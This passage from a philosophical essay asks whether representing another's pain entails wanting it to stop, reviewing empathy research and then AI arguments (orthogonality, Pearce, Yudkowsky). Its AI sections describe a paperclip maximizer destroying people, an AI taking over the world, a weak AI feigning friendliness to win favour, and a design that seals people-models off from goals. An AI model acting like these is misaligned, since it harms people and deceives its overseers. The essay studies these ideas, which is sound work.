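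Atiq also doubts that knowing what a pain is like requires resemblance. Someone who has had a migraine can know what one is like on a day when she feels well. Marshall can accept this and say she still isn't in touch with Tom's migraine, much as the blind woman who remembers the building isn't in touch with its layout. His case then depends even more on the value of being in touch.

It is also an open question whether human compassion resembles pain in the way Marshall needs. Michael and Fardo (2014) criticize the theory that people who empathize with someone's pain share an affective state with that person. In *What (if anything) is shared in pain empathy?*, they argue that the data available at the time fit other theories equally well. Suppose Ruth's concern for Tom is warm and not at all unpleasant. She might turn the music off at once, yet by Marshall's standard she wouldn't be in touch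 with Tom's pain. This is consistent with Marshall's claim that being in touch with pain motivates people, but if many kind people are like Ruth, they lack the good he describes.

### Why anyone should want to be in touch

Rupert might accept all of this and not mind that he is missing an experience of the wombat's pain, since he is missing most experiences and this one is unpleasant.

Blanchard raises a version of this worry. He sees little reason to want a faculty that would make him acutely aware of the number of stars in distant galaxies, or of blades of grass on his lawn. He sees good reason to want to be in touch with suffering, but he thinks this is because suffering matters morally. Marshall was supposed to explain why anyone should care about morality, so he can't assume that Rupert already does. Although Marshall presents his defence of morality as non-circular, Blanchard suspects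 that its force comes from morality itself. He adds that he has no better answer, and that every answer may either rely on morality in this way or fail to match morality's importance.

The objection is less of a problem for the claim about motivation. Being in touch with a pain could make someone want to end it even if nobody had any reason to want to be in touch with it. But the objection still limits what the claim can achieve, because people who would rather not be moved can avoid perceiving the pain.

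They might even be able to perceive the pain without helping. A hypothetical drug could let people feel compassion but stop them from acting on it. Rupert could take it before his walk, be in touch with the wombat's pain and leave the trap shut. By Marshall's definition he would no longer be functioning well, but that would trouble him only if he had some reason to function well. He would want to help while the drug was working, but he has no such wish when he decides whether to take it.

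### Having the same aversion

Emad Atiq tries to improve on Marshall's argument by replacing resemblance with acquaintance, an idea he takes from Bertrand Russell. Acquaintance is direct awareness of a thing, such as one's own headache, rather than belief in truths about it. Atiq treats suffering as acquaintance with both a particular pain and a particular aversion to it.

Suppose Ruth could be directly aware of Tom's pain and his aversion to it, as two people who shared a brain might be. Atiq argues that she wouldn't experience the aversion as Tom's, because nothing in an aversion identifies whose it is. She would feel averse to the pain as strongly as Tom does. On this view, anyone directly aware of another's suffering would want it to end, though they might still fail to act.

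This is very close to what Hare wanted, since the aversion is as strong as Tom's and concerns his actual pain. But Ruth gets it by having Tom's migraine, which is much more than representing it. Atiq accepts that such acquaintance may be impossible. He discusses the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana, whose brains are connected by a band of tissue. After they fell while sledging, Krista said she felt her sister's pain but it didn't hurt her. She may have been aware of the pain without minding it, or the connection may have transmitted only part of the feeling. Their mother recalled that both girls eventually cried, and Atiq isn't sure what to conclude.

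If nobody is acquainted with the wombat's pain, Rahman lacks that acquaintance as much as Rupert does. Atiq distinguishes them by how they respond to the closest substitute, empathic distress, which is hard to bear, as the acquaintance itself would be. Someone who relieves the other's pain, instead of escaping from his own distress, shows what Atiq calls intellectual courage, a readiness to hold on to uncomfortable knowledge. This also gives Atiq an answer to the example of the grass. People ignore blades of grass because they find them dull, but they turn away from suffering because they can't bear it, which Atiq compares to refusing to believe an unwelcome truth.

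But Ruth may know that the distress she feels is her own. If she takes a pill for it, she loses no acquaintance with Tom's pain, because she never had any. Atiq replies that empathy feels like contact with the other person's distress, and that people who don't have this impression should try to acquire it, if only to exercise their courage. Asking Ruth to do this for the sake of knowledge is odd when she knows the impression is false. This kind of courage also doesn't require her to help. Atiq thinks that an empathic person could bear to keep the pain in view only by helping, but a tougher person could do so without turning off the music.

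### One being or two

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, whom Marshall and Persson both draw on, gave a more radical explanation of compassion. According to Marshall (2017), in *Schopenhauer and Non-Cognitivist Moral Realism*, he thought compassion arises from the insight that beings are not really distinct. In his view, people appear to be separate individuals, but at the deepest level there is one undivided will. Compassionate people recognize this unity, which egoists miss because they mistake the appearance for reality. If Schopenhauer were right, Ruth would not need an argument to get from her own suffering to Tom's, because the two of them would be only superficially separate.

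Scholars disagree about whether Schopenhauer needed the metaphysics. Sandra Shapshay reads him as appealing to the inherent value of other beings. *Schopenhauer on the Content of Compassion* defends the traditional reading against hers, but refines it to leave some distinction between the person who feels compassion and the person who suffers.

Ingmar Persson, who raised the no-conflict problem against Hare, also reads Schopenhauer in the traditional way and rejects the view. In a review of Persson's *Morality from Compassion* (2021), Marshall (2022) reports that Persson finds the supposed unity "downright incomprehensible". Persson also argues that unless Ruth and Tom shared a consciousness, the unity wouldn't explain how his feelings could reach her. Marshall replies that Schopenhauer would probably agree that the unity is incomprehensible, since he thought reason could only make sense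 of the world of appearances. That may be good interpretation, but it does little to explain why Ruth would care about Tom.

We can also think that Tom's pain is fully real without thinking that he and Ruth are one. Sprigge (1988), in *The Rational Foundations of Ethics*, points out that a judgement about something subjective, such as the judgement that somebody has a pain, can be objectively true. The pain is there whether or not anyone else acknowledges it. So Ruth can be right or wrong about Tom's migraine even though it is private. But Rupert can judge correctly that the wombat is in pain without becoming any more inclined to open the trap.

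Persson thinks that merely imagining another's suffering from the inside can motivate someone to relieve it, with no need for a hidden unity or a belief about value. Malice, he thinks, requires some earlier dislike of the other person. If so, a torturer who hates his prisoner could imagine the pain as vividly as anyone, and his hatred would explain why he enjoys it. A torturer who picks his victims at random and has nothing against them is harder to explain, unless he dislikes something they all have in common.

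Persson understands compassion as sympathy with another's negative state. He thinks that a benevolent desire to help often accompanies it, but not always, so on his view Ruth could imagine Tom's migraine, feel sorry for him and still have no desire to help. He also thinks that people's spontaneous empathy is biased, and that reason has to direct it.

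## What human cases show

Persson holds that imagining suffering from the inside can move someone to relieve it. This is partly a claim about how people's minds work, so psychologists can help test it. But they need a way to measure how fully Ruth represents Tom's migraine that doesn't rely only on her motivation to relieve it. Otherwise the test is useless, because any failure to be moved would count as a failure to represent the migraine fully.

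A fair test needs two separate measurements. The first should show how well Ruth represents the pain, without asking whether she minds it. For example, the psychologist could ask her to guess how Tom would rate his pain out of ten and how much he would pay for an hour of silence, then compare her guesses with his answers. The second should show what she wants, preferably by requiring her to give something up to relieve Tom's pain. The first measurement tests only whether she can describe the pain and predict its effects. No questionnaire or brain scan directly shows whether she grasps what the pain is like. Many studies of empathy make only one of these measurements, and some make neither.

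### Psychopaths who imagine pain

Psychopathy is a set of traits that includes shallow emotions, callousness and a lack of empathy, along with an unstable and antisocial way of life. Researchers often measure it with a checklist named after the psychologist Robert Hare (not the philosopher R. M. Hare).

Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 121 male prisoners while they looked at pictures of hands and feet. Some pictures showed painful accidents, such as a finger caught in a door. The researchers told the men to imagine the situations happening to themselves for some blocks of pictures and to someone else for others.

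When the 37 men with the highest psychopathy scores imagined the injuries happening to themselves, they showed strong responses in the insula and the midcingulate cortex, stronger than those of the 40 men with the lowest scores. Both areas usually respond to one's own pain and to the sight of other people's. But when the high scorers imagined the same injuries happening to someone else, their insula responded less than the low scorers' did, and their ventral striatum, an area involved in anticipating rewards, responded more. Decety and colleagues suggest that these men may even find other people's distress pleasant.

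If these responses were preferences, the result would fit the imagined-case reading of Hare's claim and count against the actual-case reading. The men would be averse to the injury in the case where it was theirs and much less averse, if at all, where it was a stranger's.

However, the researchers didn't measure what the men wanted, or ask them how painful the injuries looked. A weak response in the insula could mean a man represented the stranger's pain poorly, or that he represented it well and didn't mind. Decety and colleagues also point out that these areas react to threatening or important events in general, not only to pain. The evidence for pleasure is also weak. The correlation between the striatum's response and the callous side of psychopathy was 0.21, which accounts for less than 5% of the variation between the men.

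When the high scorers imagined someone else's injury, they also showed weaker responses in brain areas that people use to work out what others think and feel. A defender of Hare could therefore argue that they may have minded the stranger's pain less because they represented it less. The pattern may not hold for everyone. *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking* reports that, in a large sample of female prisoners, psychopathy scores had no significant link to the strength of brain responses, only to differences in how brain areas worked together.

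Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) asked whether psychopaths can't respond to other people's feelings or just don't do so unprompted. They showed 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people video clips of hands interacting, some of them painfully, and later had the participants experience similar interactions themselves. When the offenders simply watched the clips, the brain areas involved in their own experiences responded less than in the comparison group. When the researchers told everybody to feel with the people in the clips, the difference became much smaller. This suggests that psychopaths can respond to other people's feelings, but *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls that interpretation somewhat speculative because the findings are purely neural.

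Other tasks show a similar split. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, people with strong psychopathic traits do about as well as others when a task explicitly requires them to take someone's perspective, and considerably worse when it doesn't. Most earlier experiments only recorded how psychopaths reacted while passively looking at pictures. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that such experiments show that psychopaths don't respond normally, but not that they can't. However, some evidence links higher psychopathy scores to more mistakes about other people's fear, happiness and sadness, even when participants are asked about these emotions.

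This helps Hare to some extent. If psychopaths usually don't bother to represent other people's pain, their indifference is weak evidence of what would happen if they did. The important question is what the offenders wanted while following Meffert's instruction, and their brain responses can't settle that. If they would then have paid to spare someone a slap, that would support the actual-case reading as a claim about what tends to happen. If they would have paid nothing, while judging the slap as accurately as anybody else, that would count against it.

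### Pleasure in other people's pain

A sadist who enjoys a victim's pain has to notice it, whereas a psychopath may never think about it. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) studied "everyday" sadism, a milder form found in people who are neither criminals nor patients. According to *The Moderating Effects of “Dark” Personality Traits and Message Vividness*, they found that sadists were more likely than other people to enjoy killing insects and to attack innocent people.

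The insect study is weak evidence about Hare's claim, because it is unclear what an insect feels, and someone can enjoy squashing one without supposing that it suffers. In a more recent and more relevant study, *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, nearly 380 people, judging by the statistical tests, read descriptions of one person hurting another emotionally. They reported how the descriptions made them feel and whether they would be willing to do something similar. People who scored higher on a measure of "affective sadism" reported more pleasure and more willingness, even after the researchers controlled for their empathy scores.

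The readers knew from the descriptions that the victims were hurt, so they could represent the pain at least by describing it, and some of them liked what they read. But the study doesn't show how well they grasped what the victims felt. An empathy questionnaire measures people's general habits, so two readers with the same score may have imagined a particular victim very differently.

The effects were also modest. With empathy held constant, a reader whose sadism score was one standard deviation higher reported about 0.17 standard deviations more pleasure. Every reader could still have had some wish that the victim's pain would stop. To refute the actual-case reading, a study would have to find individuals who had no such wish and show that they represented the pain fully.

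A finding about similarity is more awkward for Hare. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* reports that people become less aggressive towards someone when they learn that they share a first name, a birthday or a type of fingerprint with that person. Ruth would learn nothing about Tom's migraine from finding out that they share a birthday. If finding out made her kinder to him, her motivation would have changed without any new information about his pain. A defender of Hare could reply that the coincidence makes her think about Tom more, and so represent his pain better. That may be true, but the experimenters would need to measure it.

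### Imagining oneself or the other person

Most people are neither psychopaths nor sadists, and imagining someone's suffering tends to move them. Their response depends on what they imagine.

Daniel Batson, Shannon Early and Giovanni Salvarani (1997) played people a radio interview with a young woman in serious need. They told some listeners to stay objective, some to imagine how she felt, and others to imagine how they themselves would feel in her situation. According to *Acute psychosocial stress and emotion regulation skills modulate empathic reactions to pain*, imagining how another person feels may evoke empathic concern, a feeling for that person directed at their good. Imagining how one would feel in their place produces both empathy and personal distress.

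Claus Lamm and colleagues found a similar difference when people watched videos of others in pain. According to *Comparing two types of perspective taking as strategies for detecting distress*, those who imagined the other person's feelings reported more concern, describing themselves as compassionate or touched, while those who imagined themselves in the other's place were more likely to say they felt troubled or alarmed.

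Hare's exercise doesn't quite match either instruction, because Ruth has to imagine having Tom's body and mind while still thinking of the sufferer as herself. In these experiments, people who imagined themselves in the sufferer's situation felt more personal distress, and Ruth could end that kind of distress by looking away.

There is some evidence that imagining the other person's feelings also makes people more accurate. Michelle Lobchuk and colleagues asked people who cared for relatives or friends with cancer to rate the patients' symptoms, and compared these ratings with the patients' own. Carers who imagined how the patient felt tended to match the patient's ratings more closely than carers who imagined how they would feel themselves. A test of Hare needs a separate measure of representation like this one. However, *Comparing two types of perspective taking* criticizes these studies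 for measuring the carers' accuracy poorly.

Together, the results make it plausible that ordinary people who think carefully about another's pain will come to want it to stop, at least to some degree. They support the actual-case reading as a generalization about such people, though the participants only reported their feelings and did not have to give anything up.

### People who have never felt pain

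People with congenital insensitivity to pain are born largely unable to feel pain from injuries. If fully representing a pain requires knowing what it is like, they should find other people's pain very hard to represent.

In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues asked patients born unable to feel pain and a comparison group to judge other people's pain. The patients' ratings of painful situations described in words didn't differ from the comparison group's, and the two groups were very similar in how readily they saw pain in people's faces. But when the patients watched clips of painful accidents without seeing or hearing the victim react, they gave lower and more varied pain ratings than the comparison group and felt less aversion.

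People can learn a lot about pain without having felt much of it. They can know that a broken leg hurts more than a pinprick, and recognize when someone is in agony. Danziger and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily need a normal experience of pain to empathize with others who are in pain. This doesn't refute Hare, who claimed that full representation is sufficient to produce a preference, not that it is necessary. But it suggests that when ordinary people are moved by Tom's migraine, their own memories of headaches may matter less than Hare's account implies.

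The clips fit Hare's view better. When the patients judged the pain to be milder, they were also less averse to it, so representation and aversion both decreased. However, anyone who thinks an injury is minor will be less troubled by it. Testing whether knowing what the pain is like adds anything would require comparing patients with other people who gave the same clip the same rating. If the patients still minded less, their lack of experience with pain might explain it.

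Danziger's team also found that patients with more emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings, while the comparison group showed no such link. Perhaps empathetic patients care more because they represent pain better. But their concern could easily come first and lead them to represent pain accurately, because somebody who cares about other people and can't rely on her own experience has a reason to study how they react when they are hurt.

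In 2009 Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned 13 such patients and 13 other people while they observed pain. *Walking a fine line* reports that the insula and the midcingulate cortex responded in both groups. These are the areas that Decety's team examined in prisoners. Because they also responded in people who had hardly any pain of their own to recall, their activity is an even less reliable sign that someone has recreated what a pain is like. Patients with higher empathy scores also had stronger responses in areas near the middle of the brain that help people take another's perspective. The British Psychological Society's summary suggests that the patients used perspective-taking to make up for being unable to simulate the bodily side of pain.

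### Pain that doesn't bother the patient

Pain asymbolia at first seems a better counterexample, because people who have it do feel pain. In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a patient who could tell sharp from dull all over her body but didn't seem to find painful things unpleasant. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six stroke patients who could perceive and identify pain but reacted to it far less than people normally do. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about 30.

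The cause of asymbolia is uncertain. Berthier's patients had damage to the insula, but the damage often extended into neighbouring areas. According to *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, no later study has found asymbolia after damage to the insula. The patient in that paper had lost much of the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala on both sides of the brain, yet pain still affected him emotionally.

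Even if the reports are accurate, these patients don't refute Hare. Like his fakir on the bed of nails, they have pain without suffering, so there is no wish for relief that anyone could fail to share. If anything, they support his distinction between pain and suffering. They are a bigger problem for Marshall, whose argument works only if pain itself includes a demand that something change. If these patients feel pain without that demand, someone could be in touch with their pain and not be moved at all.

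To test Hare's principle, we would need to know how a patient with asymbolia responds to someone else's ordinary suffering. Suppose a woman had migraines for years and hated them, then had a stroke that left her with asymbolia. She might remember very well how much she used to mind the pain, and so understand how much Tom minds it now. If she calmly said that she could see how awful it was for him, but had no preference about whether she went through it herself, even if she would have his aversion to it, she would be a much better counterexample to Hare's principle than someone who merely doesn't mind her own headache.

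### Feeling another's pain in one's own body

People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own cheek when they see someone touch another person's cheek, and people with mirror-pain synaesthesia feel pain when they see an injury. These people come closest to the fourth grade of representation, feeling something like the pain, so if Hare is right, we should expect them to be unusually helpful.

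Ioumpa, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Neural mechanisms of costly helping in the general population and mirror-pain synesthetes*, tested whether they are. The participants were 13 women who said they had mirror-pain experiences in everyday life and 18 women who said they didn't. Each believed she was watching another participant over a video link, but she was watching recordings of an actor. The experiment had 60 rounds.

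1. The participant saw the other woman receive an electric shock or a slap on the hand with a belt. In the shock videos she could judge the pain from the woman's face, and in the slap videos only from the movement of the hand.
2. She received six credits and could give up as many as she liked. Each credit made the next shock or slap one point weaker on a ten-point scale.
3. She saw the second shock or slap. At the end she received ten cents for every credit she had kept.

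The women with mirror-pain experiences donated an average of 3.32 credits per round, and the others donated 1.94. Over the whole experiment, this comes to about €20 and €12, out of a possible €36. The first group also increased their donations more steeply as the pain got worse. But women in both groups gave more when the other woman seemed to be in more pain, so a woman didn't need to feel the pain in her own body to want to reduce it.

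This is better evidence than a brain scan alone, because the women gave up money to relieve what they thought was a real person's pain. It supports the actual-case reading for people like them. But the researchers sorted participants by one yes-or-no question asked at the end of the experiment, and a woman who had just given away a lot of money may have been readier to say she felt others' pain. When Ioumpa and colleagues used a detailed questionnaire instead, those with mirror-pain still gave more, but the evidence was much weaker. The data were only about twice as likely if the groups differed as if they didn't, which didn't meet the researchers' own standard.

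The women also had to watch the second shock or slap, so a participant who felt it in her own hand could pay to spare herself. Ioumpa's team recognize that future studies should separate concern for the victim from the wish to relieve one's own distress. A simple way to do this would be to let participants switch off the screen. If they switched it off and kept their money, they had mainly been paying to spare themselves.

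People with mirror-pain are the closest real-life match for Marshall's Ruphurt, and some evidence suggests that they have trouble separating themselves from others. In *Feeling the pain of others is associated with self-other confusion*, Derbyshire, Osborn and Brown (2013) showed participants a figure on a screen and asked them how many circles were in view. People who feel others' pain answered faster than other participants when they and the figure saw the same circles. According to *Visual perspective and body ownership modulate vicarious pain and touch*, the two main explanations of the condition are a weak sense of the boundary between oneself and others and overactivity in the brain areas that register touch.

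These women may also be more generous in general. In an earlier study, Ioumpa's team found that people with mirror-touch or mirror-pain gave more money to a stranger when they could decide how much to share. The stranger wasn't in pain, so feeling the stranger's pain can't explain the extra giving. In the later study, the women gave more whether they saw a face or a hand, although the researchers had expected the hand to make the bigger difference.

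People with these experiences may not even be more empathetic. *Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia Is Not Associated with Heightened Empathy* (Baron-Cohen, Robson and colleagues, 2016) tested the largest sample of people with mirror-touch at the time and didn't find the heightened empathy that smaller studies had reported. In Ioumpa's helping experiment, the two groups didn't differ on an empathy questionnaire either, and their scores didn't predict how much they gave.

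### Whether any of them represents the pain fully

A defender of Hare can say that none of these people fully represents another's suffering. The prisoners in Decety's study saw each picture for 1.4 seconds, which is hardly long enough to take in what a crushed finger is like for the person injured. The readers who enjoyed stories of emotional harm may have thought about the insult rather than the person insulted. People who have never felt pain lack an important source of knowledge about it. People with mirror-pain, who seem to represent another's pain more fully in at least one respect, give more money to stop it.

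This reply is reasonable given these studies, because none of them found someone who demonstrably represented another's pain fully and didn't want it to stop. But the defender needs to define full representation in advance, without mentioning motivation. He could then accept a test like the one below, which extends Ioumpa's experiment and includes people with both high and low psychopathy scores.

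1. Participants watch another person receive slaps of different strengths. They rate each slap and guess how much the other person would pay to avoid the next one. The researchers compare these answers with the other person's own.
2. Participants receive the same slaps themselves and say how much they would pay to avoid another.
3. They decide how much to pay to spare the other person, and they can leave the room at once if they would rather not watch.

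The researchers would compare only participants who did equally well in the first step. If high and low scorers on psychopathy then paid similar amounts in the third step, this would suggest that psychopaths are usually indifferent because they don't represent other people's pain properly. If the high scorers still paid much less, that would be evidence for Williams's view that the same knowledge moves people differently depending on their dispositions. This result would count against the actual-case reading only if some high scorers also showed no wish at all to spare the other person. Someone might have a slight wish to help but decide that acting on it isn't worth ten cents, so the researchers should include a round in which helping is free.

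The second step measures the preference in Hare's principle only roughly, because the participant feels the slap as himself and not as the other person. But the prices would at least show whether he would pay as much to avoid another slap as the other person would, which bears on Hare's claim that the two preferences are equally strong.

Researchers could also change how well people represent pain and see whether their motivation changes. In *The causal role of the somatosensory cortex in prosocial behaviour*, Selene Gallo and colleagues report using magnetic pulses to interfere with the brain area that registers touch on the hand. Participants' donations then followed the other person's pain less closely, but only when they had to judge the pain from a hand. Using a weak electric current to interfere with the same area also affected how participants perceived the pain. Gallo's team suggest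 that the area contributes to helping by making people perceive others' pain more accurately. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* describes another possible method, using hypnosis to make people less sensitive to their own pain.

But such experiments can't show that better representation would create a wish to help in someone who had none. Most of Gallo's participants presumably already wanted to reduce the other person's pain, and needed to see how bad it was to decide how much to give. If people who normally give nothing started to give when they perceived the pain more accurately, Hare's defenders would have strong evidence that representation can produce the wish to help as well as guide it.

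Suppose instead that one of them rates the slaps perfectly, has just felt the same slap himself, and would pay five euros to avoid another. He declines to spare the other person even when it costs him nothing, and says he has no preference either way. A defender could still insist that he hasn't grasped how much the other person's slap matters, but only by again using his motivation to stop the suffering as the measure of how fully he represents it.

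## Whether an artificial agent that models suffering would care

It may be impossible to find a person who judges perfectly how a slap feels to someone else and doesn't mind the slap at all, because nearly everyone has some dislike of pain and some feeling for others. But an engineer could try to build a machine that fits this description. It needn't have a body that feels pain or have been comforted by a parent, and its makers could train it only to judge how slaps feel. If Hare's claim is a conceptual truth, it has no exceptions, so it must hold for this machine too.

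### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that almost any level of intelligence can go together with "more or less any final goal". This is his orthogonality thesis, quoted in Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at attaining goals, whatever they are. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence, a machine that far surpasses people intellectually, whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. It turns all matter, including people, into paperclips.

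If fully representing suffering entailed preferring that it stop, and every very intelligent agent fully represented the suffering around it, then no such agent could have certain goals. But the three readings of Hare's claim rule out very different goals.

On the imagined-case reading, the paperclip machine would have to want the music to stop in the case where it is Tom, but it could want that and still go on making paperclips. On the actual-case reading, it would need some preference that Tom's actual pain stop, so it couldn't be completely indifferent or purely malicious. But a machine that would give up at most a thousandth of a paperclip to end Tom's migraine has such a preference, and Bostrom's "more or less" leaves room for an exception that small. Only the action reading, or something close to it, would rule out the machine people fear.

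### Pearce's full-spectrum superintelligence

The British philosopher David Pearce thinks that a superintelligence in the full sense would be benevolent. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, he considers the objection that some sociopaths do well on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but don't care. He answers that representation comes in degrees, and that a mind can be good at representing the formal properties of other minds but bad at representing what it is like to be them.

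Pearce imagines a "full-spectrum" superintelligence with a far more powerful version of mirror-touch synaesthesia, so that it feels everybody's pain as its own. It could then no more wantonly hurt others than it could hurt itself.

Pearce also responds to the example of Williams's torturer. In comments collected in *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), he argues that anyone who enjoys another person's panic has misrepresented it, because panic isn't enjoyable. He says the onlooker's brain releases its own opioids, which add a pleasantness to his picture of the scene that the victim's experience lacks. Pearce compares this with stimulating part of the brain so that everything seems funny, even one's own child drowning. But the torturer enjoys the scene because he knows that the rack is unpleasant for the prisoner, so his pleasure can be a response to an accurate picture.

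Pearce also argues that selfishness rests on an illusion. Each person seems to be at the centre of the world because evolution favoured creatures with that impression, but the scientific account has no such centre. He gives the example of Jane, a slave owner who knows that her slaves want freedom more than she wants her comfort, but discounts their wish because she can't feel it. He argues that this is irrational, just as it would be irrational for her to empty her savings account because she can't now feel what she will want as a pensioner.

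This is a good reply to someone who thinks that only the preferences she can feel are real. But Jane expects to *be* the pensioner, and she already cares what happens to herself. A description of the world that doesn't identify which person is Jane may be more impartial than one that does, but it doesn't tell her what to do. She could accept that nobody has a special place in the world and still want her own comfort.

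Even an agent that felt all pain as its own might cause a lot of it. People accept pain when they want something enough, as when they go to the dentist or run marathons. The women with mirror-pain in Ioumpa's experiment kept almost half their credits. Pearce's word "wantonly" allows for this, since an agent that hurts people to make paperclips isn't hurting them wantonly.

Pearce also does not promise that a full-spectrum superintelligence would be good for people as they are. He says that it might turn someone's matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel". In an interview with Ludwig Raal (2025), *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, he adds that he would press a hypothetical off-switch for all suffering, though in practice he wants the law to protect life. Tom's migraine would also end if he died, so an agent that wanted only to end his pain might be no safer for him than one that ignored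 it.

### Machines that can't know or care

Pearce also limits his argument in a way that matters more for present-day AI. In his view, a digital machine with no experience of its own may treat sentient beings well or badly, but it can neither know nor care what it is doing to them. Somebody could program it to fill the universe with bliss or misery, and it would not understand the difference.

Pearce told Raal that no classical digital computer or large language model will become a unified subject of experience. His reason is the binding problem, the question of why the activity of about 86 billion neurons produces one mind instead of many tiny separate experiences. He points out that 330 million Americans communicate with one another, yet hardly anybody thinks the United States has a mind. Pearce suspects that brains solve the problem through quantum effects that digital computers can't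 exploit. He knows this is controversial, and says of digital software waking up, "I can't rule it out".

If Pearce is right about computers, his argument for benevolence doesn't apply to the systems AI companies are now building. If he is wrong, one of them might have experiences, but for his argument to apply, it would also have to feel other beings' pain as its own. In the interview, he suggests that a reversible bridge between two brains would let one person experience the badness of another's suffering and act accordingly. Krista and Tatiana, the twins in Atiq's discussion, have something like this bridge, but Krista said that her sister's pain didn't hurt her.

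A machine without experience could still be very powerful. In a 2019 comment on Pearce's essay, Andrés Gómez Emilsson, whose blog published it, accepted that a "zombie" AI could take over the world and argued only that it wouldn't understand every subjective point of view. That makes Pearce's view compatible with Bostrom's, because the orthogonality thesis is about the ability to attain goals, and a paperclip maximizer may not need the additional ability that Pearce's superintelligence has.

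### Understanding without resembling

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains in *Sympathetic Minds* (2009) why an artificial agent might not need sympathy. Like the simulation theorists, he thinks people use their own minds as models of others, because brains are too complicated to work out from scratch. He calls this empathy. Sympathy goes further by making people wince when someone else does. Yudkowsky suggests that sympathy evolved easily from empathy, because the mirroring was already in place and shared feelings would lead parents and allies to help each other in many kinds of situations.

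An AI could predict a person using a separate model, built from whatever algorithms work best, without putting itself in a similar state. Yudkowsky writes, "You don't need to become your shoes to understand your shoes." He suggests that readers picture how such an agent sees people by thinking of themselves as a woodsaw with levers, some of which produce coins and some of which fire a bullet. The agent learns which levers to pull and in what order.

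G. Gordon Worley III made much the same point in a 2019 comment on Pearce's essay. Pearce's argument relies on a superintelligence modelling others with the same machinery it uses to model itself, as people do. Worley saw no reason to expect empathy without this shared machinery.

Pearce and Yudkowsky argued about this on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, in the comments on the *Decision Theory FAQ* that crazy88 co-wrote in 2013. Pearce claimed that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture hasn't understood it. Another commenter replied that, by the same logic, anyone who doesn't want to maximize paperclips hasn't understood their appeal.

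Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence can answer purely factual questions, such as how many paperclips an action would lead to and which plans would lead to a great many. If a machine can answer both, its makers can connect the answers to its motors so that it carries out the best plan. Anyone who thinks such a machine is impossible has to say which of these questions a superintelligence couldn't answer.

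He added that the machine could know exactly how much people want to be happy, and why they write papers about how hard happiness is to describe, without having any sympathy for them. Nothing they did would surprise it. One could define knowledge so that the machine still lacked some because it didn't feel their desire itself, but then nobody would know what it is like to be a conscious paperclip maximizer without feeling compelled to make paperclips.

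Pearce replied that understanding involves more than prediction. A scientist who can predict everything a bat does still doesn't know what echolocation is like for the bat. He doubted that he had any grasp of what it would be like to find paperclips appealing, and when he tried to compare that experience with bliss he admitted, "I'm floundering here".

Yudkowsky and Pearce mean different things by "understanding". Yudkowsky's machine predicts the effects of pain, and it can do this however accurately we like without any pain being present in it. Pearce's superintelligence feels the pain, or something like it, and so already minds it. Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on whether an agent must be moved by suffering to be dangerous, which he denies. But his argument doesn't show that an agent could feel the pain as Tom does and remain indifferent.

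### The sealed-off model

A commenter called shminux proposed a design in which even a very good model of a person would not change the machine's goals. The machine would consult the part that models people for information, but keep it separate from the core that contains the paperclip goal. Shminux thought that psychopaths and narcissists do something similar, since they can be excellent at predicting and manipulating people while having hardly any empathy for them. Most people find this arrangement repugnant, but it is a sound design for an agent that wants to keep its goals.

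Shminux was replying to Pearce's claim that a psychopath who really represented a victim's perspective as though it were his own couldn't harm the victim wantonly. He thought this could mean either that nobody can build a secure enough seal or that whatever is behind the seal isn't really a first-person perspective. Shminux assumed Pearce meant the second, which he was willing to grant because the machine could then do without first-person perspectives altogether.

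Hare faced the same choice with the word "know". If representing a perspective fully means letting it affect what one wants, then a model kept separate from the agent's own goals can never be full, however detailed it is. If it doesn't mean that, Pearce has to explain what would make the model affect those goals. Shminux allowed that examining a suffering human closely might change a machine's goals, and denied only that it had to.

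### A factory with two plans

An agent that runs a factory might have only one goal, to produce as many units as possible. Plan A makes 100 units and causes the workers suffering that measures 50 on some agreed scale. Plan B makes 99 units and causes no suffering. The agent would pick A even if it could describe every worker's pain in complete detail, because its goal doesn't include suffering.

Its makers now change the goal, so that the agent subtracts *w* times the suffering from the number of units. Plan A scores 100 − 50*w* and plan B scores 99, so the agent picks B once *w* exceeds 0.02. Plan A scores 99.5 if *w* is 0.01, so the agent still picks it, but only 97.5 if *w* is 0.05.

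A more accurate model of the workers changes the agent's estimate of their suffering but not *w*. The new estimate can change the agent's choice if *w* is above zero. If *w* is 0.01, the agent picks plan A when it estimates the suffering at 50. If a better model shows that the suffering is actually 150, plan A's score drops to 98.5 and the agent switches to B. Gallo's brain-stimulation experiments may show something like this in people, whose donations depended partly on how accurately they perceived the pain. If *w* is zero, no estimate of the suffering, however high, will make the agent switch. If *w* is negative, the agent prefers more suffering, and a better model helps it find plans that cause more.

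An agent with a *w* of 0.001 prefers that the workers' suffering stop, so it satisfies the actual-case reading of Hare's claim. It would choose plan B if both plans produced 99 units. With the actual numbers, plan A scores 99.95, so the agent picks it, and the workers suffer as much as they would under an agent that did not care about them at all.

Choosing B also doesn't show that the agent cares. If the workers would strike under plan A and the factory would lose 5 units as a result, an agent with a *w* of zero would choose B, because B would yield 99 units and A only 95. *Sympathetic Minds* describes a paperclip maximizer that is still too weak to get its own way, so it does things that will make people feel favourably towards it, which might include smiling. To learn whether an agent cares about the workers for their own sake, one would have to see what it chooses when they can't strike.

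### When the model and the goal share parts

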